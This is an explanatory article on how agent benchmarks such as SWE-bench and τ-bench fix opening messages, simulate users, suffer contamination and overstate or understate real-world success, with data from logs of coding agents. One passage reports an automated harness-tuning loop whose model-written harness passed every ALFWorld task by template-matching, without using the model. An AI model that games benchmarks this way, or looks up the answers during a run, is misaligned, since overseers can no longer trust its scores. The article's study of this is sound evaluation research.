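# Fixed opening messages, scripted users and contamination in AI agent benchmarks

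## How agent benchmarks present a task and what they hold fixed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to complete a task. It might edit files, query a database or change a flight booking, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent benchmark is a set of such tasks, each with an automatic check. The score is usually the success rate, the share of attempts that pass the check. Companies report these scores when they release a model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) also describes using them to track how far the company's models can act on their own.

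Most benchmarks pair each task with one written request, which every agent receives word for word. People would ask for the same thing in many different ways, and some would forget to mention something important. Whether using a single wording makes scores too high depends partly on what the benchmark holds fixed.

A task has five parts. The starting state is the files or records as the agent finds them. The opening message is the first request the agent receives. The tools are the actions the agent can take, such as running a command or looking up an order. The user is whoever answers the agent's questions, though many benchmarks have no user. The grader is the automatic check that decides whether the agent succeeded.

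Graders mostly test the result and ignore what the agent claims about it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The same agent can pass a task in one run, meaning one complete attempt, and fail it in the next. The score measures the model together with the harness, the software that passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls.

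### A coding task in SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, whose format most coding benchmarks have since followed. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. For each one, the agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and it has to produce a patch, a file of edits that resolves the issue.

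One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a component called HuberRegressor crashed when its input consisted of true/false values, and that it should convert them to numbers, as a related component already did. The maintainers fixed this by using an option of an existing function. Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, wrote its own small conversion function. Its patch was clumsier, but it passed because the grader runs tests and does not compare the patch with the maintainers' version.

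The tests come in two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the maintainers' fix is in place, so they check that the patch cures the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch breaks nothing else. The HuberRegressor task has one fail-to-pass test and nine pass-to-pass tests. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, put the rule in symbols. Write b for the old code, g for the maintainers' fix and b ⊕ g for the code with the fix applied, and let t(s) be 1 if test t passes on code s and 0 if it fails. Then:

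- t(b) = 0 and t(b ⊕ g) = 1 for every fail-to-pass test;
- t(b) = 1 and t(b ⊕ g) = 1 for every pass-to-pass test.

An agent's patch solves the task only if the patched code passes every test in both sets. There is no partial credit, and the agent does not see the tests.

The original SWE-bench has no user, so the agent can't ask for more information. The issue text, 195 words long on average, is its only information about what somebody wants. Jimenez and colleagues took some care to ensure that the text gave enough information for a solution. They dropped tasks whose tests call functions that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess their names from the issue.

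In the first experiments, a search program picked out some files and the model wrote one patch, so the models were hardly agents. The best one solved 1.96% of the tasks. Current systems explore the code, edit it and run it before they submit. Anthropic reports that the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, rose from 40% to over 80% within one year.

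### A customer-service task in τ-bench

In many jobs, the agent doesn't receive a complete written order and has to find out what the customer wants through conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in such conversations. Its retail part has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, tools for reading and changing the records, and 115 tasks. An airline part adds 50 more tasks. The agent must also follow a written company policy, which covers matters such as when a customer may return an item and what the agent must confirm before it acts.

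A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. He would prefer the keyboard to have a coloured backlight, or no backlight if that isn't available. He pays attention to detail and wants everything settled in one go.

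In the run that Yao and colleagues print, the simulated customer opened with his order number and said that he wanted to make a couple of exchanges, but didn't name the items. The agent checked his identity and asked for details, and he described the keyboard. He mentioned the thermostat only after the agent had exchanged the keyboard. The second exchange failed because the shop allows one exchange per order, and its policy tells agents to collect all the items first. The agent was at fault for overlooking that rule, but the customer might well have got both exchanges if he had named both items in his first sentence.

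The grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. If the customer has asked for information, it also searches the agent's replies for the required facts, such as a price, and the agent must pass both checks. A pass does not prove good service. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after processing a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. Conversely, Anthropic describes a run that the grader counted as a failure even though Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

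That run came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It adds a telecom setting in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, both the user and the agent can operate tools, much as a caller to technical support restarts a router. Like τ-bench, *T1-Bench* (2026) has a simulated customer, working tools and a fixed set of records.

### Fixed, complete, scripted and simulated

People who discuss these benchmarks often run four properties together. They can come apart, and each could affect the score in its own way.

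An opening message is fixed if every run of the task begins with the same text. SWE-bench uses fixed opening messages. τ-bench instead fixes a private instruction, from which the model that plays the customer writes a new opening message in each run. The goal stays the same, but the wording changes, and which facts come first may change too.

A message is complete if it states every fact needed to determine what result the grader will accept. Anthropic gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where some tasks asked the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for the script in one particular place, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. SWE-bench has similar gaps because its issues are messages from real people to maintainers who already knew the code. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites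 a 2024 review in which 76% of the issues were at least somewhat underspecified and 39% were too vague to show what a successful solution would look like.

King and Flanigan replaced each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a short query that keeps the intent but deliberately omits key details. This opening message is the same in every run, and a simulated user who knows the full issue answers the agent's questions. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the agent asks. With GPT-5-mini, a standard coding agent solved 34.3% of the tasks. The same model solved 58.8% when instructed to list the information it lacked and get it by talking to the user.

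The other two properties concern what happens after the opening. With a scripted user, the designers write the replies in advance, or at least fix the order in which the facts come out. With a simulated user, a language model makes up the replies during the conversation, within its instructions. Wu and colleagues see a weakness in each. A simulated user left to improvise behaves differently depending on the model that plays it, so changing the model changes the task. A user whose every line is written in advance cannot respond to anything the agent does.

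Their own benchmark, UserSWE, falls somewhere between the two. The designers say they "freeze the agenda and not the wording". They decide in advance what the opening request is, which facts the user may reveal, and whether the user is clear or vague, and right or wrong about the cause of the bug, in each turn. The simulator chooses which fact to raise next and how to phrase it.

| Benchmark | Same opening text in every run? | Does the opening state all that the grader requires? | Who answers the agent? |
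|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Yes | Often, with many exceptions | Nobody |
| τ-bench | No, only the private instruction is the same | Left to the simulated user | A simulated user |
| Dialogue-SWEBench | Yes | No, by design | A simulated user |
| UserSWE | Yes | No, more facts follow in later turns | A simulated user with a preset manner |

### Why designers fix the message

The simplest reason to fix the opening message is fairness between agents. If two agents received different requests for the same task, one could score higher because its request was clearer. Wu and colleagues fix the opening so that every agent starts from the same point, which removes this explanation for a difference in scores.

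Fixing the text also removes one source of random variation, which is the reason King and Flanigan give for it. Results can vary a lot between runs of the same task. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks in an average run, but the probability that it would pass the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. The task and the database stayed the same between runs. The agent's model ran at its least random setting but the simulated customer's did not, so much of the variation probably came from what the customer said.

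Other researchers should also be able to repeat the test later and get a similar result. A text file stays the same, but a simulated user depends on a particular model, which its owner may withdraw. King and Flanigan therefore chose a model that anyone can download and keep to simulate the user.

The last reason is the grader. It accepts only one final database, or whatever passes one set of tests, so the request has to lead to that result. If an instruction in τ-bench did not say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and one of the runs would fail through no fault of the agent. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, fixed whatever was ambiguous and repeated the process. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the ones that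 agents rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with an agent built on one model, GPT-4 Turbo, may have biased the tasks. Anyone who rewrites a request has to make sure that it still leads to the same result, which takes work.

These are good reasons for comparing agents on the same text. They do not bear on whether the text resembles what users would send.

### Contamination

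Another weakness of a benchmark whose messages never change is that its tasks can end up in models' training data. Contamination is a model's prior exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions, in training or through a search during the test. OpenAI gave it as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comparing it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

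A model that has seen only the text of a SWE-bench issue may recognise the project and the complaint but still has to find and repair the fault, whereas a model that has seen the maintainers' patch can try to reproduce it. The issues and patches are both public, usually a click apart on GitHub, so an agent with an internet connection could look up the fix during a run. A τ-bench task keeps the customer's instruction and the correct actions in the same record, and the designers have published these files, so a model trained on them is exposed to both.

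Jimenez and colleagues limited leaks within the task by cutting off the issue's discussion when work on the fix began. To guard against exposure in training, they proposed to keep collecting issues newer than the model under test. Wu and colleagues block the agent's access to material that would reveal the solution.

Contamination and a fixed message can both raise a score, and rewording the message may affect both at once. A lower score after rewording could mean that the model had memorised the original text, or that the new request was harder to understand. An unchanged score would not show that the model had never seen the solution, because a model that has memorised the patch may need only the project's name and a hint of the bug, which most rewordings would keep.

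Even without contamination, a success rate on one message per task measures only how often the agent succeeds when it receives that message. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) observe in *RealSWE* that coding benchmarks generally tie each task to a single description, whereas the requests people type to coding agents tend to be shorter and less detailed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. Both observations suggest that benchmark scores overstate success with real users, but neither proves it, because an agent can sometimes find a missing fact in the code or ask for it, and a long, formal issue report may contain a good deal that no agent needs.

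## The statistical argument: when a fixed message raises the score

To say that a fixed message overstates success is to compare two averages. For a task t, let p_t(m) be the chance that the agent passes when it receives the message m. The designers choose one message for each task, m*, and the benchmark score estimates the average of p_t(m*) over the tasks. Users would send many different messages. Let q_t(m) be the share of a stated group of users who would send message m. These shares make up the group's message distribution, and its success rate on the task is the sum of q_t(m) × p_t(m) over all the messages. The gap is the difference between the two, averaged over the tasks:

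gap = average over t of [ p_t(m*) − Σ q_t(m) p_t(m) ]

A positive gap means the benchmark overstates success with those users. Professional programmers and first-time customers of a shop write different messages, so the same benchmark can overstate success for one group and understate it for the other.

### What the argument has to assume

The case for a positive gap rests on three premises:

- The agent's chance of success depends on the message.
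- Users send messages other than the designers' one.
- The designers' message gives a better chance of success than users' messages do on average.

The first two are easy to accept, but they only show that the gap may differ from zero. Suppose the designers had drawn each message at random from those that users send. Some messages would be easier than average and others harder, but the expected value of p_t(m*) would equal the users' average, and over hundreds of tasks most of the differences would cancel out. So fixing a message creates no upward bias by itself. The bias arises only if the message is easier than typical ones, or if the model or its developers already know it.

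The effect of a feature that all the messages share does not average out. Every request in SWE-bench is a GitHub issue. If issues are easier to act on than the requests people type to an agent, the score is too high, and adding a thousand more issues won't correct it.

Comparisons with alternative prompts show that a default prompt can make a score too high or too low. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that their meanings can be compared. Some published scores were near the top of the range that other prompts produced, which the paper calls prompt inflation. Others were near the bottom, and a few fell far below the rest. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that the original instructions tended to inflate the scores of four early OpenAI models on short word puzzles. They beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5%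 of cases, and for the model davinci they scored 21 points higher on average. Those models are several generations old and did not act as agents, so the result shows that default prompts can tend to inflate scores but is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

A benchmark can end up with an easy message if its designers try several and keep the best. *State of What Art?* defines a model's maximum performance as its success rate on the best wording and its average performance as the mean over all wordings. The maximum can be far higher than the average. On a rhyming puzzle, two small open models, Falcon and Vicuna, each reached 74% with their best wording but averaged 17% and 15%, respectively. Yao and colleagues made a milder change when they rewrote ambiguous τ-bench instructions, but they also removed a kind of flaw that real customers' requests may well have.

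The maximum is sometimes the right number. If a company builds an agent into a product that always sends it the same carefully worded template, the agent's score on that template applies directly to the product.

### Three effects that add up

A single figure for the gap doesn't explain what causes it. The designers' message may have clearer wording than users' messages or contain more facts, and users may make up for a poor opening by answering questions later. Four success rates, for the same agent on the same tasks, separate these possibilities:

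- B, with the benchmark's original text;
- R, with the same facts reworded as users would put them;
- F, with only the facts that users give, in one message and with no replies afterwards;
- C, with a whole conversation that starts from those same messages.

The difference between the benchmark and real use is then

B − C = (B − R) + (R − F) + (F − C)

The first bracket is the text effect, the second the information effect and the third the conversation effect. R and F each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the three effects always add up to the total. The formula for the gap at the start of this section stops at F because it assumes the user sends one message and then stops replying. C is the relevant figure when users keep replying.

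Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a benchmark gap in the same way. They built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, and every image classifier they tried did worse on them. They wrote the drop as the sum of an adaptivity gap (from tuning models on the old test set), a distribution gap (from a difference in the kind of photograph) and a small random error. They could not separate the adaptivity and distribution gaps for any single model, because nobody can measure success on all the photographs that might have gone into a test set. Agent researchers are better placed, since they can write the reworded and shortened requests and run the agent on them.

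The size of each effect depends on the order of the steps. A casual tone might lower the score when half the facts are missing but not when all of them are present. In the order used here, that drop counts towards the information effect, although wording contributes to it. The text effect also includes any gain from contamination.

Kim and colleagues' RealSWE can supply the first three rates, because its variants change either the wording or the facts while keeping the task and the reference fix the same. RealSWE has no conversation, but the experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) does. It split complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a math problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who wants to know when he will have 60. The model received the original text, all the pieces at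 once as a list, or at most one piece per turn from a simulated user. Comparing the original with the list gives the text effect, since both contain the same facts.

Average success fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65% when the facts arrived gradually. This 25-point drop is the sum of all three effects, because the comparison starts from a complete message, so it shouldn't be read simply as harm done by conversation. In the Jay example, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before he's ready for the snowball fight, which nobody could answer from that message alone. The later turns raised success greatly from that starting point, but not to the level reached with complete instructions. The same reading applies to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), in which the best coding agents solved roughly 50% of tasks from a full specification and 25–27% when a simulated user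 revealed the requirements gradually.

Conversation after the same opening message can also lower the success rate, for instance if the user insists on a wrong explanation of the bug. How much conversation changes the result depends on the agent. In Wu and colleagues' UserSWE, GPT-6 Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third turn and first by the eighth. A fixed message can therefore rank agents in the wrong order, even when their average score is roughly right.

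### An invented example

The success rates below are invented. Suppose that an agent passes 62% of a benchmark's tasks on the original text, and 60% when someone rewords the requests and keeps every fact. Among its users, 12% send full requests, on which it succeeds 60% of the time, and 88% send sparse ones, on which it succeeds 50% of the time. (The 88% matches the share of sparse requests that Kim and colleagues counted among real messages to coding agents.) If nobody replies to the agent, its success rate with these users is

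0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 50% = 7.2% + 44% = 51.2%

Now suppose that the users do reply. They answer its questions and point out what it got wrong, and success rises to 70%.

| What the agent receives | Success rate | Row above minus this row |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 62% | |
| The same facts, reworded | 60% | Text effect: +2 points |
| The facts users give, in one message | 51.2% | Information effect: +8.8 points |
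| The same messages, with follow-up turns | 70% | Conversation effect: −18.8 points |

The effects sum to −8 points, so the benchmark understates success by 8 points, even though its message is easier than the users' messages in both wording and content. Someone who ran only the first three conditions would find a drop of 10.8 points and conclude that the benchmark overstates success.

That conclusion would be correct for some uses. If users send their requests in the evening and collect the results in the morning, they aren't there to reply, so their success rate is 51.2% and the benchmark overstates it by 10.8 points. If users do reply, the benchmark still overstates success unless the follow-up turns add at least 10.8 points. For example, if replies raised success only to 56%, the benchmark would be 6 points too high.

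The information effect also depends on the mix of users. If half of them sent full requests, success without replies would be 55% and the effect would shrink to 5 points, with no change to the agent or the tasks.

### Tuning to a public set of messages

The invented text effect of 2 points could grow if developers work with the public messages for long enough. They change a prompt, a tool or the model's training, run the benchmark and keep the change if the score goes up. Some changes, such as a better way of searching files, raise p_t(m) for almost any message. Others work only because of something particular to the benchmark's text. A developer who looks only at the score will keep both kinds. With enough attempts, developers will also keep some changes that scored well only by chance.

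*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) examines a process that automates this loop. One model reads an agent's runs and scores and rewrites the agent's harness, and the process keeps the version that scores best. In an extreme case from ALFWorld, a simulated home in which an agent does household chores, the harness for a very small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and passed every task in the tuning set, but no longer used the model at all. The code recognised requests by fixed templates such as "find a … and put it in …", and looked up where each of 47 objects was likely to be. A request to "stick a mug in the microwave" would not have matched that template.

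Testing the harness on new tasks did not expose the problem. The harness and its counterparts for larger models scored almost perfectly on tasks kept out of the tuning, including new types of chore, but those tasks came from the same benchmark and followed the same patterns. Ding and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, the model that rewrote the harness, had already learned about ALFWorld in training. If so, the harness's developer, in this case a model, supplied the knowledge of the benchmark, and the agent under test needed none.

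Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method with a clear gain, Ding and colleagues attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting, or tricks specific to the benchmark, and another 14% to extra computation. They detected no overfitting in four of the five cases with a clear gain on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. But in two of those four, the tuned harness did worse than the original on tasks not used for tuning, so they probably missed some overfitting.

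Other experiments disagree about how much tuning carries over to new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found limited benefit on Terminal-Bench tasks left out of the tuning. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a real gain on new tasks, but a smaller one than on the tuning tasks. A harness tuned with GPT-5.4 and then given to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised success from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tuning tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on the others. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a harness tuned with one model raised other models' scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points, and presents this as evidence of generality. This is weak evidence that tuning carries over to new tasks, because the other models faced the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and a harness full of hints about those tasks would help any model. The paper's test on a different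 benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is more persuasive, because the harness did worse only on the three smallest projects, and only marginally.

Training can have the same narrow effect. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites IFBench, an instruction-following test whose designers found that models trained on a small set of checkable instructions did poorly on new ones.

Accuracy can drop on a new test for reasons other than tuning. Researchers had tuned classifiers on ImageNet, the larger collection, for most of a decade, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on Recht and colleagues' new photographs. If tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning, but they tended to lose slightly less. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their new photographs, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level, so the more likely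 cause was that the new test was a little harder.

Removing a benchmark's own prompts doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either, because a new harness may suit one model better than another. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the custom prompts and tool formats of several benchmarks with one common harness, and some scores rose while others fell. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%.

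The tuning experiments make it plausible that tuning raises success only on the public wording of a request. But they mostly change the task itself, so a direct test would need to keep the task the same and reword the request.

### Why more runs of the same message don't help

Running a task many times on its original message improves the estimate of p_t(m*) but gives no information about p_t at any other message. In the invented example, a thousand runs per task would estimate the 62% very precisely but leave the other three rates unknown.

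Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, show that rewording a prompt can change a score by much more than its margin of error. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, how many times the word "mango" appeared in a list of 15 items. It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% of the time when the list came first. Each figure rests on 500 runs with freshly made lists, so the usual formula gives the first a margin of error of about 4 points, yet the other wording scored 27 points higher. The margin covers chance variation between lists but not the effect of the wording, because the wording was the same in all 500 runs.

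Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Clark first described in 1973, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts. A researcher who tests people on a few nouns and a few verbs, then draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, has treated a sample of words as if it were the whole language. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same mistake in brain-scan research. In their simulations, the usual analysis overstated the strength of the evidence most when there were many participants and few words or pictures. Extra participants made the result look more certain without making it more general, and extra runs of one message do the same for a benchmark score. The fallacy inflates confidence in the score but not the score itself, which may still be too low.

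Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure the two kinds of variation separately. For repeated runs of one message, they take the share of passes on each task, p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails each task, and 0 if it passes every task half the time. For wording, they divide the success rate on paraphrases by the success rate on the original text. An agent that passed every run of the original and failed every paraphrase would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

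Rabanser and colleagues cap their second measure, a ratio, at 1, so an agent that does better on the paraphrases than on the original wording gets the same value as one that does equally well on both. The plain difference between the two success rates shows which is higher.

τ-bench generates a new opening message for each run, so repeated runs sample different messages. But they sample only what one language model would write when playing a customer, and no number of simulated runs can show whether real customers write that way.

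## Logs of deployed agents: what real users ask for and how

To judge whether a benchmark's fixed message is easier than a typical request, we need to know what users send. The most direct evidence is recorded sessions, which are whole conversations between a user and a deployed agent. Most public sessions are about programming, because developers can store the conversation next to the code it produced.

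### How often users object and agents ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each conversation with a coding agent and links it to the resulting code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages from over 700 projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

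Baumann and colleagues measured how often users object to what the agent has done by having a language model classify each message, given the conversation before it. The categories were correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure and simply carrying on. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, or about half of turns in total.

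The agent wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because a change of mind ("actually, let's do X instead") also counts as a correction under the labelling instructions. The labelling model also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human labellers on whether the user was pushing back in 79 of 100 messages.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a lower rate of pushback. It studied 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, assistants built into a code editor, that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and committed to public projects. Of 74,998 messages, 24.0% reported something broken and 7.2% redirected an assistant that had missed the point. At most about 31% did either, and some of those must have been bug reports that opened a session, before the assistant had done anything.

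Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, which Baumann and colleagues note is far below the rate in an earlier study at Anthropic. Their example of such a stop uses a special tool for asking the user questions, so the count may miss questions in ordinary text. Agents asked more often, in 6.8% of turns, when the user wanted code written or restructured.

A benchmark without a user therefore leaves out a good deal of correction from the user, but few questions from the agent. If the first attempt fails the hidden tests, a real user might have noticed the fault and got it fixed two messages later.

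### What a first request contains

For RealSWE, Kim and colleagues compared the opening messages in SWE-chat with the problems that benchmarks give to agents. They took the first message from each of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier snapshot and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a bug. Users had not written most of these. Language models had written 542, nearly all of them plans that Claude Code had drafted, and other tools had inserted 273. Kim and colleagues removed these and 56 others, such as messages containing only a link, which left 718.

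The benchmark sample was 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from larger projects. GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each real request and benchmark problem into fields based on GitHub's standard forms for reporting issues. People who checked its work on the real requests found 93.2% of the assignments fully appropriate.

| Type of request | Field | What it covers | Real requests with this field | Benchmark problems with this field |
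|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Problem statement | What goes wrong, including error output | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bug | Desired behaviour | What should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug | Reproduction steps | Actions or code that trigger the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug | Environment | Operating system and software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug | Additional information | Anything else, such as links or dates | 26.9% | 47.8% |
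| Feature | Problem statement | The new or changed function | 99.7% | 100% |
| Feature | Motivation | Why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature | Additional information | Anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Requests that contain only a problem statement, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", make up 64% of real requests and 2.5% of benchmark problems. Including requests that also give additional information, but nothing else, raises the shares to 88% and 7%.

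Real requests also differ from benchmark problems in style. Kim and colleagues classed 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal. About half of the real requests were commands, while nearly nine in ten benchmark problems were plain statements. The two groups did not differ consistently in how certain the writer sounded or in the use of the first person.

These counts cover what a request states, which can differ from what the agent needs. An agent told that a server crashes on empty input can infer that it shouldn't crash, but not whether it should return an empty list or an error message, and the hidden tests may accept only one of these. Whether the missing field changes the result depends on the bug.

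SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each issue, describing the behaviour that the tests will check. These requirements didn't come from the people who reported the problems, and Kim and colleagues counted them together with the issue text. Their comparison still reflects what agents receive in the benchmark, but it exaggerates how thorough GitHub issues are.

The removal of the 542 machine-written messages matters more. It makes sense for a study of how people write, but deployed agents receive those messages too, and a machine-written plan is likely to be more complete than a line typed in a hurry. If all 542 were full requests, about 632 of the 1,260 messages agents received, or 50%, would be sparse. A change of that size nearly halved the information effect in the previous section's invented example. Nobody has sorted the plans into fields, so 50% is only a rough lower limit,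 but the 88% figure covers only what people type and shouldn't be applied to everything an agent receives.

### Long messages with little in them

Real requests in Kim and colleagues' sample average 1,427 characters, which is 15% to 49% shorter than the averages for four coding benchmarks (1,672 to 2,776). One would expect a larger difference, because the real requests contain only about half as many fields (1.4 against 2.9).

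Pasted error messages probably explain part of this. They count as part of the problem statement, so a request can run to a full page and still have only one field. Tang and colleagues found pasted logs in 8.8% of all messages in their collection. Benchmark problems have long problem statements too. When Kim and colleagues cut benchmark problems down to the fields that users usually give, they still averaged 1,417 characters.

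*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports that problems in SWE-bench Verified have a mean length of 189 words but a median of 143, because some are very long. A few enormous logs could similarly raise the mean length of real requests above the median.

Length is therefore a poor test of whether a benchmark's requests are realistic. Comparing only the averages could make the benchmarks look nearly right. Trimming each problem to 1,427 characters could remove an error log but keep the sentence about desired behaviour, which users tend to leave out.

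The average length also depends heavily on whose messages are counted. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found that first messages in sessions from JetBrains programming tools averaged 30.7 words. The requests in Kim and colleagues' sample were about five times as long, even assuming eight or nine characters per word, which allows for a lot of code.

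### Sparse requests are often clear

A request that only states a problem may still be precise. Wu and colleagues studied this for UserSWE using 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant that a company had deployed internally. They kept the 13,530 in which the code changed. A language model labelled how each session opened, given the conversation and a summary of what eventually turned out to be wrong. The researchers read ten sessions in each category and agreed with every label, which is reassuring but a small check for so many sessions.

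The labels record whether the user describes the symptom clearly and, separately, whether they suggest a cause. "Exported dates are one day early" is a clear description, while "the export looks off" is vague. A user who adds that the timezone may have been converted twice is suggesting a cause, which may be right or wrong.

| Opening message | No view of the cause | Correct view | Mistaken view |
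|---|---|---|---|
| Clear symptom | 53.0% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Vague symptom | 22.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The remaining 1.35% fitted none of these categories. About three-quarters of users opened with a clear symptom, and a similar share had no view of the cause. Some users with no view may have been asking for a new feature, which has no cause to diagnose.

The message about the exported dates would count as sparse in Kim and colleagues' scheme and clear in this one, so their 88% does not mean that agents can't tell what most users want. Baumann and colleagues' sessions suggest the same. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and corrects the details. Vague requesters, who leave most decisions to the agent, were less common.

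Benchmarks with a simulated user have a different problem. According to Wu and colleagues, most of them simulate someone who describes the symptom clearly and is right about the cause. Users opened that way in only 19% of real sessions, and stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on the same issue in only 0.72%. Much of the drop is because most sessions ended sooner, but even among those that lasted five turns, the share was 2.81%.

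### The collections do not represent one another

To test whether any one of these collections represents the messages that real users send, Slinko and colleagues applied the same labels to several of them. Their own data came from 4,782 JetBrains sessions. A language model sorted each user message into one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, explaining code, planning or running a command. They then sampled 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections: SWE-chat, SpecStory exports like those that Tang and colleagues used, and DataClaw, to which people donate their agent conversations.

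Users sent at least three messages in 33% of sessions in the JetBrains sample, 52% in SpecStory, 59% in DataClaw and 70% in SWE-chat. In these longer sessions, SpecStory users most resembled JetBrains users but did more planning. The DataClaw sessions consisted largely of short instructions to run something, and the SWE-chat sessions largely of running things and planning.

In all of the logs, users' requests differed from the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 45% of the messages in the longer JetBrains sessions. In the rest of those messages, users asked for other kinds of help, such as explanations, reviews and plans. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was for help understanding code, at 18.2% of messages.

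The labels are rough. Three language models agreed on 76% of them on average, and there are no human labels to check them against, so Slinko and colleagues make only a qualitative claim about the public collections. The large differences in session length, however, don't depend on the labels. They conclude that a benchmark should name the users it is meant to represent and measure what those users do, which seems right.

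The logs also differ in language, which matters for rewording. English made up only 60% of the messages that Tang and colleagues studied, with Chinese at 18.5% and Japanese at 8.3%, whereas SWE-chat is mostly in English.

Three of these publications also draw at least partly on SWE-chat, so they aren't fully independent evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions from SpecStory and SWE-chat. Kim and colleagues' 718 requests come from SWE-chat, and so does the model for the simulated user in SWE-INTERACT. If the people who installed Entire.io are unusual, all three could reflect that. The JetBrains and UserSWE sessions are separate but private, so outsiders can't recheck the labels.

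### Outside programming

Comparable analyses for other kinds of agent are scarce. There are large studies of how people use ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, but as Tang and colleagues point out, they mostly sort conversations by topic or occupation. Those categories don't show how often a customer leaves out an order number, or names one item and remembers the second later, as the customer in the τ-bench example did.

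Research on customer service tends to simulate customers rather than use logs of real ones. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a language model plays a dissatisfied customer based on a profile, a communication style and a description of the bad experience. It is instructed to write natural messages of 1 to 50 words. The designers chose that length, so it isn't evidence of how real customers write, though they may well write that way.

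The claim that real users send harder messages is supported by much less evidence for τ-bench and its successors than for SWE-bench. Extending the 88% figure from programmers to airline passengers would be a guess.

### What the logs leave open

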